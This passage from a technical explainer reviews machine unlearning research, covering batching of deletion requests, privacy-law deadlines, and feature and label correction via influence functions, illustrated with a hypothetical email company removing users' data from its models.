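FIT's filter could protect the model by failing to delete someone's data. For example, "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are almost identical, but the name is the part that matters. The loss test is supposed to catch such cases, and Xu and colleagues checked it on invented people who shared a name but had different details. GPT-4o also rated the sensitivity of the filtered text on a five-point scale, averaging between 1.5 and 2 for each model. They conclude that the filter is safe, but an average doesn't rule out a skipped phone number, and skipping even one would leave a request unfulfilled.

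The loss test could miss such a number in a long request. Suppose FIT averages the loss over a 2,000-word request. A 20-word chunk whose loss is one unit higher than the rest raises the average by only 0.01. If its loss is the same as the rest, leaving it out doesn't change the average, whatever it contains. Xu and colleagues also protect chunks with rare words, but they note that word frequencies are often unavailable for proprietary training data. A company could add a simpler rule that the filter must never skip a name, number or address.

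The filter creates another privacy problem because the company has to keep the deleted text, or at least numerical representations of it, to compare with new requests. These representations may themselves be personal data. ALKN avoids this by recording only which weights earlier requests changed.

### Small changes are easier to reverse

ALKN and FIT both preserve utility by changing less of the model, but compression may undo small changes. Companies often compress a model to save memory by rounding its weights to a few possible values. In an example from Xu and colleagues, unlearning moves a weight from 2.301 to 2.413. If 4-bit compression rounds both values to 2.286, the weight in the compressed model is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

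The study concludes that large changes to the weights cause the model to fail, while changes that are too small let deleted information return. Compressing Llama-3-8B to four bits reversed much of the forgetting achieved by most methods, but FIT kept most of its own. Further training on retained or unrelated data brought back some deleted information under every method, though FIT was again the most resistant.

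This weakens the case for judging a repair by utility alone. A company might remove 300 emails from a model with almost no loss of ability, then partly restore them by compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. It would have to repeat its deletion tests on the compressed model.

### Giving the update a natural stopping point

Another way to prevent over-unlearning is to change the goal of the update. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DareU, which trains a small classifier to guess whose data an answer is based on. The language model then answers questions about the forget set, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that the classifier does not trace to the person who asked for the deletion. A penalty keeps the language model's predictions on retained data close to those of the original model.

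The classifier's score cannot fall below zero, and nonsense doesn't get the highest reward. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about an invented author. The original model's correct answer scored 0.9998, a retrained model's plausible but wrong answer scored 0.006, and a collapsed model's repetition of the word "keen" scored 0.28. Because DareU gives lower scores a higher reward, it would reward the plausible answer most. Gradient ascent would instead reward the repetition, to which the original model assigns a lower probability.

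In practice, the stopping point is only approximate. The classifier identified the source of about 88% of answers correctly, so it can keep penalizing answers that no longer contain anything from the deleted data. After one pass over the data, Llama-2-7B's answers about forgotten TOFU authors overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41, close to the retrained model's 0.38. After three passes, the model had over-unlearned, and the overlap was 0.27. But the overlap on retained authors fell only from 0.797 to 0.784, so the over-unlearning did little further damage.

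Lu and colleagues also removed a forget set over five rounds and found that DareU stayed close to retraining in both forgetting and utility, though there may still be a noticeable gap. When they removed 400 question-answer pairs in one operation, the overlap on retained authors was 0.80, compared with 0.92 for a retrained model. The gap was about the same when they removed 200 or 800 pairs, which suggests that it comes mostly from running the procedure, regardless of how much data is removed. If each run caused such a loss, the total loss over repeated runs could be large, but the five-round result suggests that the losses do not simply add up.

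DareU takes more computing time than simpler methods but less than retraining. Removing the 400 pairs took 471 seconds, compared with 137 for NPO and 1,224 for repeating the fine-tuning without them. DareU saved more time on a set of longer texts, where it took 27 minutes and retraining took over two hours.

Continuing requests also complicate the use of a classifier. Lu and colleagues train it on everyone's data, so it may retain traces of users who leave. They note that a company can discard it after unlearning. But if more requests are coming, the company must either keep a classifier trained on deleted data or train a new one without that data.

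### Retained data and longer sequences

All three repairs need retained data. ALKN uses it to choose which weights to change, FIT uses it for its gentlest unlearning method, and DareU uses it for both its penalty and its classifier. A company that has lost most of its training emails should therefore not expect the same results.

The tests are also short compared with the life of a commercial model. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested up to seven requests, alternating between news articles and books, and Lu and colleagues tested five rounds. Xu and colleagues ran the longest test, with 300 requests, so none of these methods has been shown to work for thousands of single-sample requests. Xu and colleagues generated all their records with GPT-4o and fixed the order of the requests in advance. They acknowledge that real requests may vary more in timing and content, and that they have not tested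 models with 70 billion parameters or more.

It is hard to predict what would happen in a longer sequence. Under FIT, the similarity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the reference on retained records fell from 0.87 after 60 requests to 0.76 after 240, but was 0.78 after 300, so the decline may have stopped. If it instead continued at the average rate between 60 and 300 requests, similarity would be about 0.5 after a thousand.

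A company that receives a hundred requests a month, each to remove one email, would reach the limit of this evidence in three months. If each departing user had 150 emails and the company removed them one at a time, it would reach that limit with the second user.

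## When does grouping requests into batches help, and when does it harm?

If the company processed its hundred monthly requests in weekly batches, it would reach 300 updates in almost six years, compared with three months if it processed them one at a time. Each update would then remove about 23 emails, and a larger update might do more damage than a small one. Experimental results conflict on which schedule is better. Splitting a large batch prevented serious damage to one family of language models, but in other tests it made little difference or made the damage worse.

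### What the company saves by waiting

Batching lets the fixed steps of an update, such as loading and testing the model, run once per batch instead of once per request. Waiting can also make some work unnecessary. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, study neural networks that estimate the answers to database queries. They suggest collecting changes to the database and working out the net result before updating the network. A record that someone adds on Monday and deletes on Thursday then never reaches the network. Similarly, the email company could remove a conversation once if both participants ask for its removal.

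For strongly convex models, batching saves much more, because the number of training steps grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. Suppose one deletion moves the best weights by at most a distance $s$, and each training step on the remaining data leaves a fraction $c$ of the distance to them. A batch of $m$ deletions moves the best weights by at most about $ms$, so the number of steps needed to get within a distance $\tau$ of them is

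$$k = \frac{\ln(ms/\tau)}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

If each step halves the distance and $\tau$ is a thousandth of $s$, a single deletion takes 10 steps and a batch of a hundred takes 17. Processing the hundred deletions one at a time would take about 1,000 steps.

Grouping matters even more for Langevin unlearning. In Benarroch and colleagues' test, each new request needed 474 more steps than the one before. These increases total about 580,000 steps over 50 requests but only 4,700 over five. Five batches of ten would therefore take far less computation than 50 single deletions, unless larger requests made the number of steps grow much faster.

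A company that publishes its weights also gains from publishing fewer versions. Under Shang's guarantee for a whole sequence, four releases need a fifth as much noise as a hundred if the permitted error is the same. An attacker who compares two versions will probably learn less about any one person if a hundred people's data was removed between them.

### One large correction or many small ones

Guo's one-step correction becomes less accurate as the batch grows. The company calculates the step from the curvature of the loss at the current weights, but the curvature changes as the weights move. The error therefore grows with the square of the step's length, and removing $m$ samples can make the step $m$ times as long. For the models that Guo and colleagues consider, the slope that remains after the correction is at most

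$$\frac{4\gamma C^2 m^2}{\lambda^2 (n-m)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights, $C$ a limit on the gradient of any one sample's loss, and $\gamma$ a limit on how fast the curvature changes.

If the dataset is large, $n-m$ hardly changes over a hundred deletions. The limit for one deletion can then serve as the unit of error, and separate corrections add up:

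| How the company removes 100 emails | Limit on the error | Hessians to compute |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 100 | 10,000 units | 1 |
| 4 batches of 25 | 2,500 units | 4 |
| 10 batches of 10 | 1,000 units | 10 |
| 100 single deletions | 100 units | 100 |

By these limits, a running allowance for errors like Guo's, set at 10,000 units, would cover 10,000 single deletions but only one batch of a hundred, after which the company would have to retrain. Warnecke and colleagues saw the same trade-off between accuracy and computation when they split one update into ten.

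However, these are worst-case figures. The combined step is a hundred times as long only if the gradients for all the emails point in the same direction. If the gradients are equally large but unrelated, they partly cancel and the step is about ten times as long. Its squared error is then about 100 units, no more than for a hundred separate corrections. A large batch is therefore least accurate when the requests resemble one another.

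The company must also calculate each single correction from the weights left by the previous one. If it calculates all hundred from the original weights and Hessian, they add up to the same change as one batch correction with that Hessian, so splitting the batch gains nothing.

A second Newton step is usually a better remedy than splitting the batch. The company would calculate it from the whole remaining slope, as in Shang's method. If the first step ends close enough to the lowest point, the second removes most of the remaining error, and the company computes two Hessians instead of a hundred.

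### Removing 128 passages at once

No such formula exists for deep networks, so the evidence comes from experiments. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that unlearning in several small batches did far less harm than unlearning in a single large batch. They used plain gradient ascent, without a retain set, on three sizes of GPT-Neo, an openly available language model. The forget sets were 200-token passages from its training data that other researchers had identified as fairly easy to extract.

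Each update used every passage in the batch. Jang and colleagues continued training until the model's average scores on two measures of memorization were no higher for these passages than for text it had not been trained on. Memorization accuracy is how often the model's most likely next token is the correct one. Extraction likelihood is how much of a passage the model reproduces when prompted with openings of different lengths.

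The table gives the models' average accuracy on nine tests of language, common sense and science. Each figure after unlearning is an average over five runs, each of which starts from the original model and uses a different random choice of passages.

| Model size | Original model | 1 passage removed | 32 removed at once | 128 removed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 43.4% | 43.2% | 39.9% | 35.9% |
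| 1.3 billion | 49.8% | 49.4% | 49.7% | 44.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 52.3% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 44.4% |

For the two larger models, removing 32 passages at once did no more harm than removing one, but removing 128 at once lowered average accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points. When Jang and colleagues instead removed the same 128 passages in four successive chunks of 32, average accuracy hardly fell. The earlier chunks stayed forgotten while the models unlearned the later ones.

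Forgetting 128 passages in one batch did more damage than forgetting them in chunks of 32, even though it took fewer updates. Each pass over a batch was a single update, and the two larger models needed 6 to 10 updates for the full batch. With chunks, they needed about 14 to 20 in total, with an average of about 11 to 14 for the first chunk and one or two for each later chunk.

Part of the damage probably came from overshooting. Training could stop only after a complete update, and the last update sometimes pushed memorization accuracy far below the 34% threshold. In the worst run of the largest model, memorization accuracy ended at 16.5%, and accuracy on the nine tests fell to 34.8%. In the best run, the figures were 31.5% and 50.2%. But another run ended at 31.1%, almost as close to the threshold, and still scored only 38.7% on the tests, so overshooting can't explain all of the damage.

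The learning rate may have put the large batch at a disadvantage. Jang and colleagues chose the rate in tests with 32 passages and also used it for 128. Higher rates had harmed the model, while lower rates had preserved its accuracy but not made it forget enough within ten passes. A lower rate with more passes might have made the large batch safer.

The content of the passages also mattered. When Jang and colleagues removed eight passages at a time from the 1.3-billion-weight model, its performance fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Enron emails, 2.8 for biomedical articles and 4.5 for patent descriptions. They suggest that removing structured text, such as lists of emails or computer code, does less damage than removing ordinary prose. This is mildly encouraging for the email company, although its users' messages may contain more prose than the Enron samples did.

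The nine tests can also miss some of the harm. After unlearning 32 passages, the 1.3-billion-weight model had almost the same accuracy as before, but its score for writing replies in conversations fell from 11.5 to 8.5. Jang and colleagues compared the two schedules only on the nine tests, so unlearning in four chunks may have damaged the models' writing more than the results suggest.

The experiment supports removing passages in small batches rather than one at a time or all at once. Jang and colleagues report that splitting a batch into smaller updates, while still trying to forget the whole batch, worsened the models' general abilities. The largest model needed 6 to 10 updates to forget a single passage, nearly as many as it needed for a batch of 32. If each of 127 further passages took one or two updates, removing all 128 separately would take roughly 135 to 265, compared with 14 to 17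 for the same model when the passages were removed in four chunks.

### Removing 320 passages in ten batches

The same method failed on another family of models, even in small batches. In *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024) took 320 passages from the same collection and removed them from OPT-2.7B in ten batches of 32. Under plain gradient ascent, average accuracy on the nine tests fell by more than 18 percentage points. The conversation score fell from 13.7 to 0.47, which means the model had practically lost the ability to reply.

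Most of this damage happened early in the ten batches, with both scores reaching their lowest point after only two. In separate tests, a single batch of 32 reduced OPT-2.7B's average accuracy from 53.8% to 37.0%, but reduced GPT-Neo-2.7B's only from 52.2% to 51.9%. The choice of model therefore made far more difference than the last eight batches.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the contrast. GPT-Neo's data contained many duplicates, which may have helped it keep its abilities. The developers of OPT had removed duplicates and added text from other sources.

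The results also depended on when unlearning stopped. Lee and colleagues added a third measure of remaining memory, the average probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and required the model to meet the threshold for all three. In one run on OPT-1.3B, the three thresholds were only about one pass apart, but the damage at each was very different:

| Point in the run | Average accuracy on the nine tests |
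|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 51.5% |
| Extraction likelihood below its threshold (pass 4) | 51.2% |
| Memorization accuracy below its threshold (pass 5) | 40.5% |
| Average probability below its threshold (pass 5) | 35.5% |

A batch of 32 would have appeared harmless if unlearning had stopped at the first threshold, but continuing to the last would have ruined the model. Stopping early is also risky, because a model that satisfies the looser measures can still reveal text. In one example, a model that had met the threshold for extraction likelihood still reproduced the licence notice it was supposed to forget.

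Using retained data preserved OPT's accuracy better than using small batches did. POP, proposed by Lee and colleagues, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained passages, using 32 passages in each update. After one batch, OPT-2.7B's accuracy was 52.2% with POP and 37.0% with gradient ascent alone. After ten batches, POP had reduced accuracy by 9.6%. A simpler version, which trained the model on the retained text without comparing its predictions with the original model's, left accuracy at only 42.1% after one batch.

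### Databases and images

Kurmanji and colleagues found that whether they deleted rows from a database in one operation or in five smaller ones usually made little difference to the errors in queries about the remaining rows. They deleted about a tenth of the rows, all from one range, such as people aged 30 to 35 in a census.

On the census data, the two schedules gave almost the same results for two kinds of network. On data about forest land, a single operation was better for two of the unlearning methods with the network that estimated quantities such as sums, but not with the one that estimated how many rows a query would return.

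One of those two methods was full retraining, which starts from scratch each time, so its final result should not depend on the schedule. The difference may be random variation between training runs. If so, the advantage of a single operation may also be random for the other method, which combines gradient ascent with training on the remaining rows.

Errors did not build up over the five deletions with any method that also trained on the remaining rows. They did build up with plain gradient ascent, but that method had failed even in a single operation. Its average error on count queries about the remaining census rows was 153%, compared with 16% after retraining and 17% after some further training on those rows.

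Computing time can still determine whether batching helps. On the census data, further training was 11.5 times faster than full retraining for the first network but only 1.8 times faster for the second. If each small deletion takes as long as one large one, five small deletions take less than half as long as a full retraining for the first network, but almost three times as long for the second.

Image classifiers provide a test of whether a company can prepare its updates in advance. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, remove images using adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that the model misclassifies them. For each image in the forget set, AMUN finds a nearby adversarial example and trains the model on it with the wrong label that the model already gives it. This training therefore contradicts little of what the model has learned,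 and mainly makes it less confident about the original image.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed 5,000 of a classifier's 50,000 training images in five requests of a thousand. One version of AMUN created new adversarial examples from the current model at every request, and another used examples prepared from the original model. The version with new examples forgot slightly better at every step. The researchers explain that each update shifts the boundaries between classes a little, so the prepared examples gradually become less suitable. However, preparing examples in advance lets a company respond faster. The comparison did not measure how accurate the model remained.

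Other results in the same study suggest that a large batch need not do more harm than a small one if the company adjusts the settings to its size. The researchers chose the learning rate separately for removing 10% and 50% of the images, each in one operation:

| Method | Images removed | Accuracy on new images | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN with a retain set | 10% | 93.5% | 94.3% |
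| | 50% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| AMUN without a retain set | 10% | 91.7% | 94.3% |
| | 50% | 89.4% | 91.9% |

Removing five times as many images did not widen the gap to the retrained reference model, with or without a retain set. Results were 2 to 3 percentage points worse without a retain set for both removal sizes.

Gradient ascent was much less predictable without a retain set. Using it to unlearn 10% of the images reduced accuracy on new images to 5.1%, worse than guessing among ten classes. After trying to unlearn 50%, the model kept 92.7% accuracy, but it still classified every image in the forget set correctly, and an attacker could still tell that those images had been in the training data. The researchers had searched for good settings in both cases.

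### Why the results conflict

The most direct contradiction is between Jang and colleagues, who found that splitting a batch protected the model, and Wuerkaixi and colleagues, who found on TOFU that splitting did more damage.

Overlap between requests can reduce the number of updates needed or cause over-unlearning. Jang and colleagues suspect that later chunks took so few updates because the passages resembled one another, so the model had already partly forgotten them. They benefited from this overlap because they checked the model after every update and stopped as soon as it had forgotten enough. With a fixed number of steps per request, the overlap leads to over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues also report that some batches in a sequence changed nothing, perhaps because many of the passages shared sources and styles.

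The stopping rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared the schedules at equal forgetting. Their experiment also included a retain-set penalty, which Jang's did not. A large batch of gradient ascent suppresses common words, and nothing restores them without such a penalty. The penalty gives each update some protection, so the main risk when it is used may be disturbing the same weights repeatedly. This would fit both results, but nobody has tested it by running both schedules on the same model with and without a penalty.

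An average over a large batch also makes a poor stopping rule. Some emails are harder to forget than others, and in a batch of 128 the harder ones keep the average above the threshold while the model goes on unlearning emails it has already forgotten. With chunks of 32, the company can stop separately for each chunk. A large batch would have the same advantage if the company dropped each email from the update once the model had forgotten it, as NPO approximately does.

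The order of the requests may matter too. In Jang's experiment, the first chunk required most of the updates, so its content probably had the greatest influence on the damage. A company could begin with emails that are easy to remove and check the model before moving on to longer prose. It could also alternate between subjects, which did less harm in Wuerkaixi's test with books and news articles. But it would have to wait until it had collected several requests before it could reorder them.

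### How long a company may wait

Privacy law limits how long a company can wait to fill a batch. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to erase data without undue delay and to tell the person within one month what they have done. They can take two further months if requests are complex or numerous, but they must explain the delay within the first month. The month is a maximum, so a company that could easily act sooner may not be allowed to wait for a fuller batch.

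The California Consumer Privacy Act gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend once by another 45 days. California's Delete Act covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect deletion requests from a state website at least once every 45 days and process them within another 45 days. This effectively makes batching the normal way to handle requests, at least for the brokers' records.

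It is less clear how these deadlines apply to trained models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or the model itself. Under a California law in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of revealing it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had developed with its users' photos. None of these sets a separate deadline for unlearning one person's data from a model the company may otherwise keep.

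The model can keep revealing someone's data while their request waits for the next batch. If requests arrive evenly, the average wait is about 15 days with monthly batches and about three and a half days with weekly ones. If the model reveals a former user's phone number to strangers twice a day, it will do so about 30 times during the average wait under the monthly schedule and about seven times under the weekly one.

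A company can reduce this risk by applying a filter like the one in *CURaTE* immediately, then removing the data from the weights in the next batch. The filter doesn't help if people have downloaded the model, because they can run the model without the filter. A company that plans to publish its weights should therefore process all waiting requests first.

### Choosing a schedule

The best schedule depends mainly on the unlearning method, the available data and the urgency of the request:

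| Situation | Suitable schedule |
|---|---|
| The company can retrain the model overnight | One batch, as late as the law and the risk of disclosure allow |
| The model is convex and each update corrects inherited errors | One large batch, with a few more training steps than a single deletion needs |
| The company uses a one-step correction and the requests are similar | Small batches with fresh calculations, or one batch and a second correction |
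| The company has a language model but no retain set | Small chunks, with a check after every update and a copy of the previous weights |
| The company has a language model and a good retain set | Either small chunks or one batch, after a trial of both |
| The model is already revealing private data | An immediate filter, then removal as soon as possible |

For its language model, the company could run the trial on emails that nobody has asked it to delete. It would remove the same few hundred from two copies of the model, all at once from one and in chunks from the other. To make the comparison fair, it would have to choose a learning rate for each schedule and stop both copies at the same level of forgetting. It should then test both how well the copies write and how many questions they answer correctly.

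## What is gained by unlearning features or labels instead of samples?

Batching changes when the company deletes emails, but the company still deletes whole emails, which is wasteful when only a few characters in each are the problem. If the leaked phone number appears in 5,000 emails of 100 words each, deleting them removes half a million words to get rid of one number.

Warnecke and colleagues object both to this loss of good data and to the time deletion takes when the affected samples are spread across every shard. The loss matters most when a feature is common. If the company has a million emails, the 5,000 messages are only 0.5% of them, and a model retrained on the rest would probably be almost as good. But if a bank wants its credit model to stop using marital status, deleting the affected records would leave no data, because every customer record has an entry for it. *Benchmarking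 Federated Machine Unlearning methods for Tabular Data* (2025) notes a related difficulty. Removing a column changes every row, so the forget set and the retain set are the same, and a retain-set penalty has no unchanged samples to protect.

### Replacing the old samples with corrected ones

Warnecke and colleagues replace each affected sample $z$ with a corrected version $\tilde z$, for example the same email with the phone number overwritten. To estimate how this would have changed the weights, let $L(\theta; D)$ be the original training loss, $\ell$ the loss on one sample and $\theta^*$ the trained weights. Consider the loss

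$$L(\theta; D) + w\Big(\sum_{\tilde z}\ell(\tilde z,\theta) - \sum_{z}\ell(z,\theta)\Big).$$

When $w$ is 0, this is the original loss. When $w$ is 1, the old versions cancel out and the corrected ones take their place, so the lowest point is the model the company wants. The slope is zero there. To find the point without retraining, Warnecke and colleagues approximate the slope by a straight line around $\theta^*$:

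$$0 \approx \nabla L(\theta^*; D) + H(\theta - \theta^*) + wG, \qquad G = \sum_{\tilde z}\nabla\ell(\tilde z,\theta^*) - \sum_{z}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the original loss. The first term is zero because the original training ended at the minimum of that loss. Setting $w$ to 1 and solving for the change in the weights gives the second-order update, $\Delta = -H^{-1}G$. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function because it measures how strongly a sample influences the result.

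The first-order update leaves out the Hessian and uses a small constant $\tau$ instead, so $\Delta = -\tau G$. This is equivalent to one step of gradient ascent on the old emails and one step of ordinary training on the corrected ones. The company can use it even if the rest of the training data is gone, but has to find $\tau$ by trial and error.

Both updates also work for labels, where the corrected sample has the same input and a new label. Removing an input feature altogether is harder, because the new model has fewer weights than the old one. Warnecke and colleagues get round this by setting the feature to zero in every sample. If a model begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding them up, a zero contributes nothing to the sum:

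$$\sum_{k}\theta_k x_k = \sum_{k\neq f}\theta_k x_k \quad\text{when } x_f = 0.$$

Every prediction and loss is then the same as if feature $f$ did not exist, so training leads to the same values for the other weights. The company can therefore set the column to zero, calculate the update and then delete the input along with its weights. This works for linear models and many neural networks. It can fail in a network that first rescales each sample by the average of its inputs, because including the zero changes that average.

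### An example with two features

Suppose a linear model predicts how urgent an email is from two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the email contains the word "deadline", and the second, $x_2$, is 1 if it names a certain client. The prediction is $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$. Training minimizes half the squared error on each email plus $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, a penalty on large weights. There are three training emails:

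| Email | "Deadline" | Client | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Training gives the weights 0.875 and 1.375. The company then has to remove the client, so it sets $x_2$ to zero in emails B and C. The gradient for an email is its prediction error multiplied by its inputs. For B it changes from $(-0.75, -0.75)$ to $(-2.125, 0)$, and for C from $(0, -0.625)$ to $(0, 0)$. The changes sum to $G = (-1.375, 1.375)$.

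| Method | Weight on "deadline" | Weight on client |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| First-order update, $\tau = 1/3$ | 1.333 | 0.917 |
| Second-order update | 1.563 | 0.688 |
| Second-order update with the Hessian of the corrected data | 1.333 | 0 |
| Retraining on the corrected emails | 1.333 | 0 |
| Deleting B and C, then retraining | 0.5 | 0 |

The company deletes the client's weight at the end, so only the weight on "deadline" matters. The second-order update overshoots because its Hessian is computed from the old data, in which two of the three emails name the client. With the Hessian of the corrected data, the update would be exact because the loss is quadratic. For large networks, Warnecke and colleagues do estimate the curvature from corrected data. The first-order update is right when $\tau$ is $1/3$, but the company could not know that without retraining.

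*Unlearning to Protect* (2026) uses an even simpler method on a trained network. It sets the removed feature's first-layer weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The feature can no longer affect the model's output, but the other weights are still those learned while the feature was available. In this example, the weight on "deadline" would stay at 0.875. Deleting the two emails gives a weight of 0.5, because it also removes the evidence that B was both about a deadline and very urgent.

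### Names, web addresses and personal attributes

Warnecke and colleagues first tested their updates on logistic regression with four datasets. They removed personal names from a spam filter and web addresses from a detector of malicious Android apps. In census data used to predict income, they set the marital status, sex and race of randomly chosen people to zero, and in medical data they did the same with age, sex and body mass index. They averaged the results over 100 random choices of what to remove.

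They measured removal by the gradient residual, the slope that remains after the update. On three of the four datasets, the second-order update left a residual about a tenth as large as that of any other approximate method. With up to 120 features removed or changed, both updates lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, and the same was true of a small neural network.

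Accuracy fell much further when they required a certificate. They set a strict limit ($\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$) and added more noise as they changed more features. The second-order update stayed close to retraining for up to about 60 features, while most other methods lost accuracy quickly at 20 or fewer. On the spam and malware data, where removing a word or address affects many samples, the certified models became much less accurate.

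On the malware data, retraining took 6.82 seconds, the second-order update 0.63 seconds and the first-order update 0.02 seconds. The second-order update was therefore about 11 times faster than retraining, and the first-order update more than 250 times faster. (The paper lists speed-ups of 4 and 90, which don't match its own measurements.) How much time the second-order update saves depends on the number of features, because the work of inverting the Hessian grows with the cube of that number:

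| Dataset | Features | Retraining | Sharding, 5 shards | Second-order update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 | 0.007 s | 0.030 s | 0.0002 s |
| Census | 81 | 2.94 s | 1.65 s | 0.03 s |
| Malware | 2,081 | 6.82 s | 1.51 s | 0.63 s |
| Spam | 4,902 | 1.52 s | 0.56 s | 5.42 s |

For the spam filter, the second-order update took more than three times as long as retraining. None of the four models takes more than seven seconds to retrain, so a company that still had the data would have little reason to use an approximate update instead.

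### A phone number in a text model

The second experiment, with the phone number inserted into *Alice in Wonderland*, is closer to the email model. The network generated text one character at a time, and after training the number was its most likely completion of the sentence in which Alice gives it.

To remove the number, they replaced it with a phrase of the same length from the book, such as "into the garden". Familiar phrases worked better than random characters, because the model already knew how to write them and its weights had to change less. The researchers measured the result by exposure, a score that is high when the model finds the secret number much more probable than other sequences of the same length. They tested numbers of 5, 10, 15 and 20 digits:

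| Method | Average exposure for the four lengths |
|---|---|
| Original model | 43 to 109 |
| Further training on the corrected text | 31 to 57 |
| First-order update | Below 0.001 |
| Second-order update | Below 0.001 |
| Retraining | 0 |

Further training kept the model's accuracy high but left the telephone number easy to extract. Both updates removed it, and accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than 1,000 samples were affected. The corrected models did not simply recite the replacement phrase. One completed the sentence as "My telephone number is mad!", which suggests that they were imitating the general style of the book.

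The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining. The second-order update was 28 times faster, even though it ran on a CPU while retraining ran on a GPU. A single correction replaced up to 2,000 single-sample deletions. But the test was easy in some respects, because the phone number always followed the same words. A real phone number appears in signatures, forwarded messages and all kinds of sentences, and the company has to find each occurrence before correcting it.

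### Wrong labels on images

In the third experiment, Warnecke and colleagues simulated sabotage by swapping labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For example, some cats were labeled "truck" and some trucks "cat". The swaps lowered the accuracy of a network with 1.8 million weights from 87% to about 77% on average. They tried to restore the accuracy by correcting the labels after training.

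With 2,500 wrong labels, both updates came close to the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. The updates restored less accuracy as the number of wrong labels rose, and no approximate method could adequately undo 10,000 wrong labels, a fifth of the training set. Sharding gave the lowest accuracy overall, but its accuracy did not fall with more wrong labels because it retrained every sub-model on the corrected labels.

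The first-order update took about 10 seconds, the second-order update 20.8 seconds and retraining more than 15 minutes. Further training on the corrected labels also took about 10 seconds and worked as well as the first-order update, so a company that only wants to repair mistakes may not need a special unlearning method. Wrong labels do harm only by lowering accuracy, but a secret like the phone number can remain in a model that performs perfectly well.

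### Why large corrections fail

The error depends on how many samples change and by how much. For strongly convex losses, Warnecke and colleagues proved that the gradient residual after each update is at most

$$\underbrace{(1+\tau\gamma n)\,\gamma_z M\,|Z|}_{\text{first order}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_z^2\gamma''}{\lambda^2}\,M^2\,|Z|^2}_{\text{second order}},$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of affected samples, $M$ the total size of the changes to the features of a sample, $n$ the number of training samples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. The other symbols limit how fast the gradients and the curvature change.

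As with Guo's correction, the second-order limit grows with the square of the number of affected samples. This is a drawback because widespread leaks are the main reason for correcting features. But replacing a few digits makes $M$ small, whereas deleting the whole email changes everything in it.

The first-order limit is lowest when $\tau$ is zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the theorem doesn't show that the first-order update helps. The evidence that it helps comes from the experiments.

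Errors can also add up over successive corrections, as with Guo's method for deleting samples. Unlearning features or labels instead of samples reduces the number of updates, since one correction can cover thousands of emails, but errors still need to be controlled between requests.

Researchers have since tried to make repeated corrections faster or more accurate. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) reuses the result of one second-order calculation for later requests that resemble the first. In tests on linear regression and a small three-layer network, these requests took about 1/82 of the usual time.

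Han, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Independence Criterion in Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, address uneven removal. For example, if a lender's customers can withdraw details they gave voluntarily, and those at fault in some dispute do so most often, the remaining data distort the relationship between inputs and labels. An ordinary influence-based update does not properly adjust for this. Han and colleagues add a loss term that compares how strongly the labels depend on the inputs with how strongly the model's predictions depend on them. They report better accuracy than earlier methods when removal is uneven.

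### How far influence functions can be trusted in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain why this is rarely true of neural networks. Developers usually stop training before it converges, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, so the Hessian may have no useful inverse. Warnecke and colleagues use the standard remedy, damping, which adds a small constant along the Hessian's diagonal. With damping, however, the calculation no longer estimates the effect of retraining on different data.

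Influence functions have performed poorly in tests on large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, then used influence functions to find which examples had caused a harmful answer. The best of three influence methods ranked a harmful example first only 7.3% of the time. LiSSA, which Warnecke and colleagues use to estimate the Hessian's effect in large networks, did so 0.3% of the time. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, was right 97.7% of the time. The influence methods did well only on easier tasks, such as when half of the examples were harmful.

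Li and colleagues blame errors in estimating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They consider it a more basic problem that a large change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour much. Sindlinger and colleagues got more mixed results with GPT-2-type models they trained themselves. The examples scored as most influential were relevant on average, but often did not contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

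These experiments used influence functions to search for the responsible samples. The email company can instead find the relevant emails by searching its archive for the phone number. It needs to know whether the update removes what the model learned from those emails, and the evidence on that is less direct.

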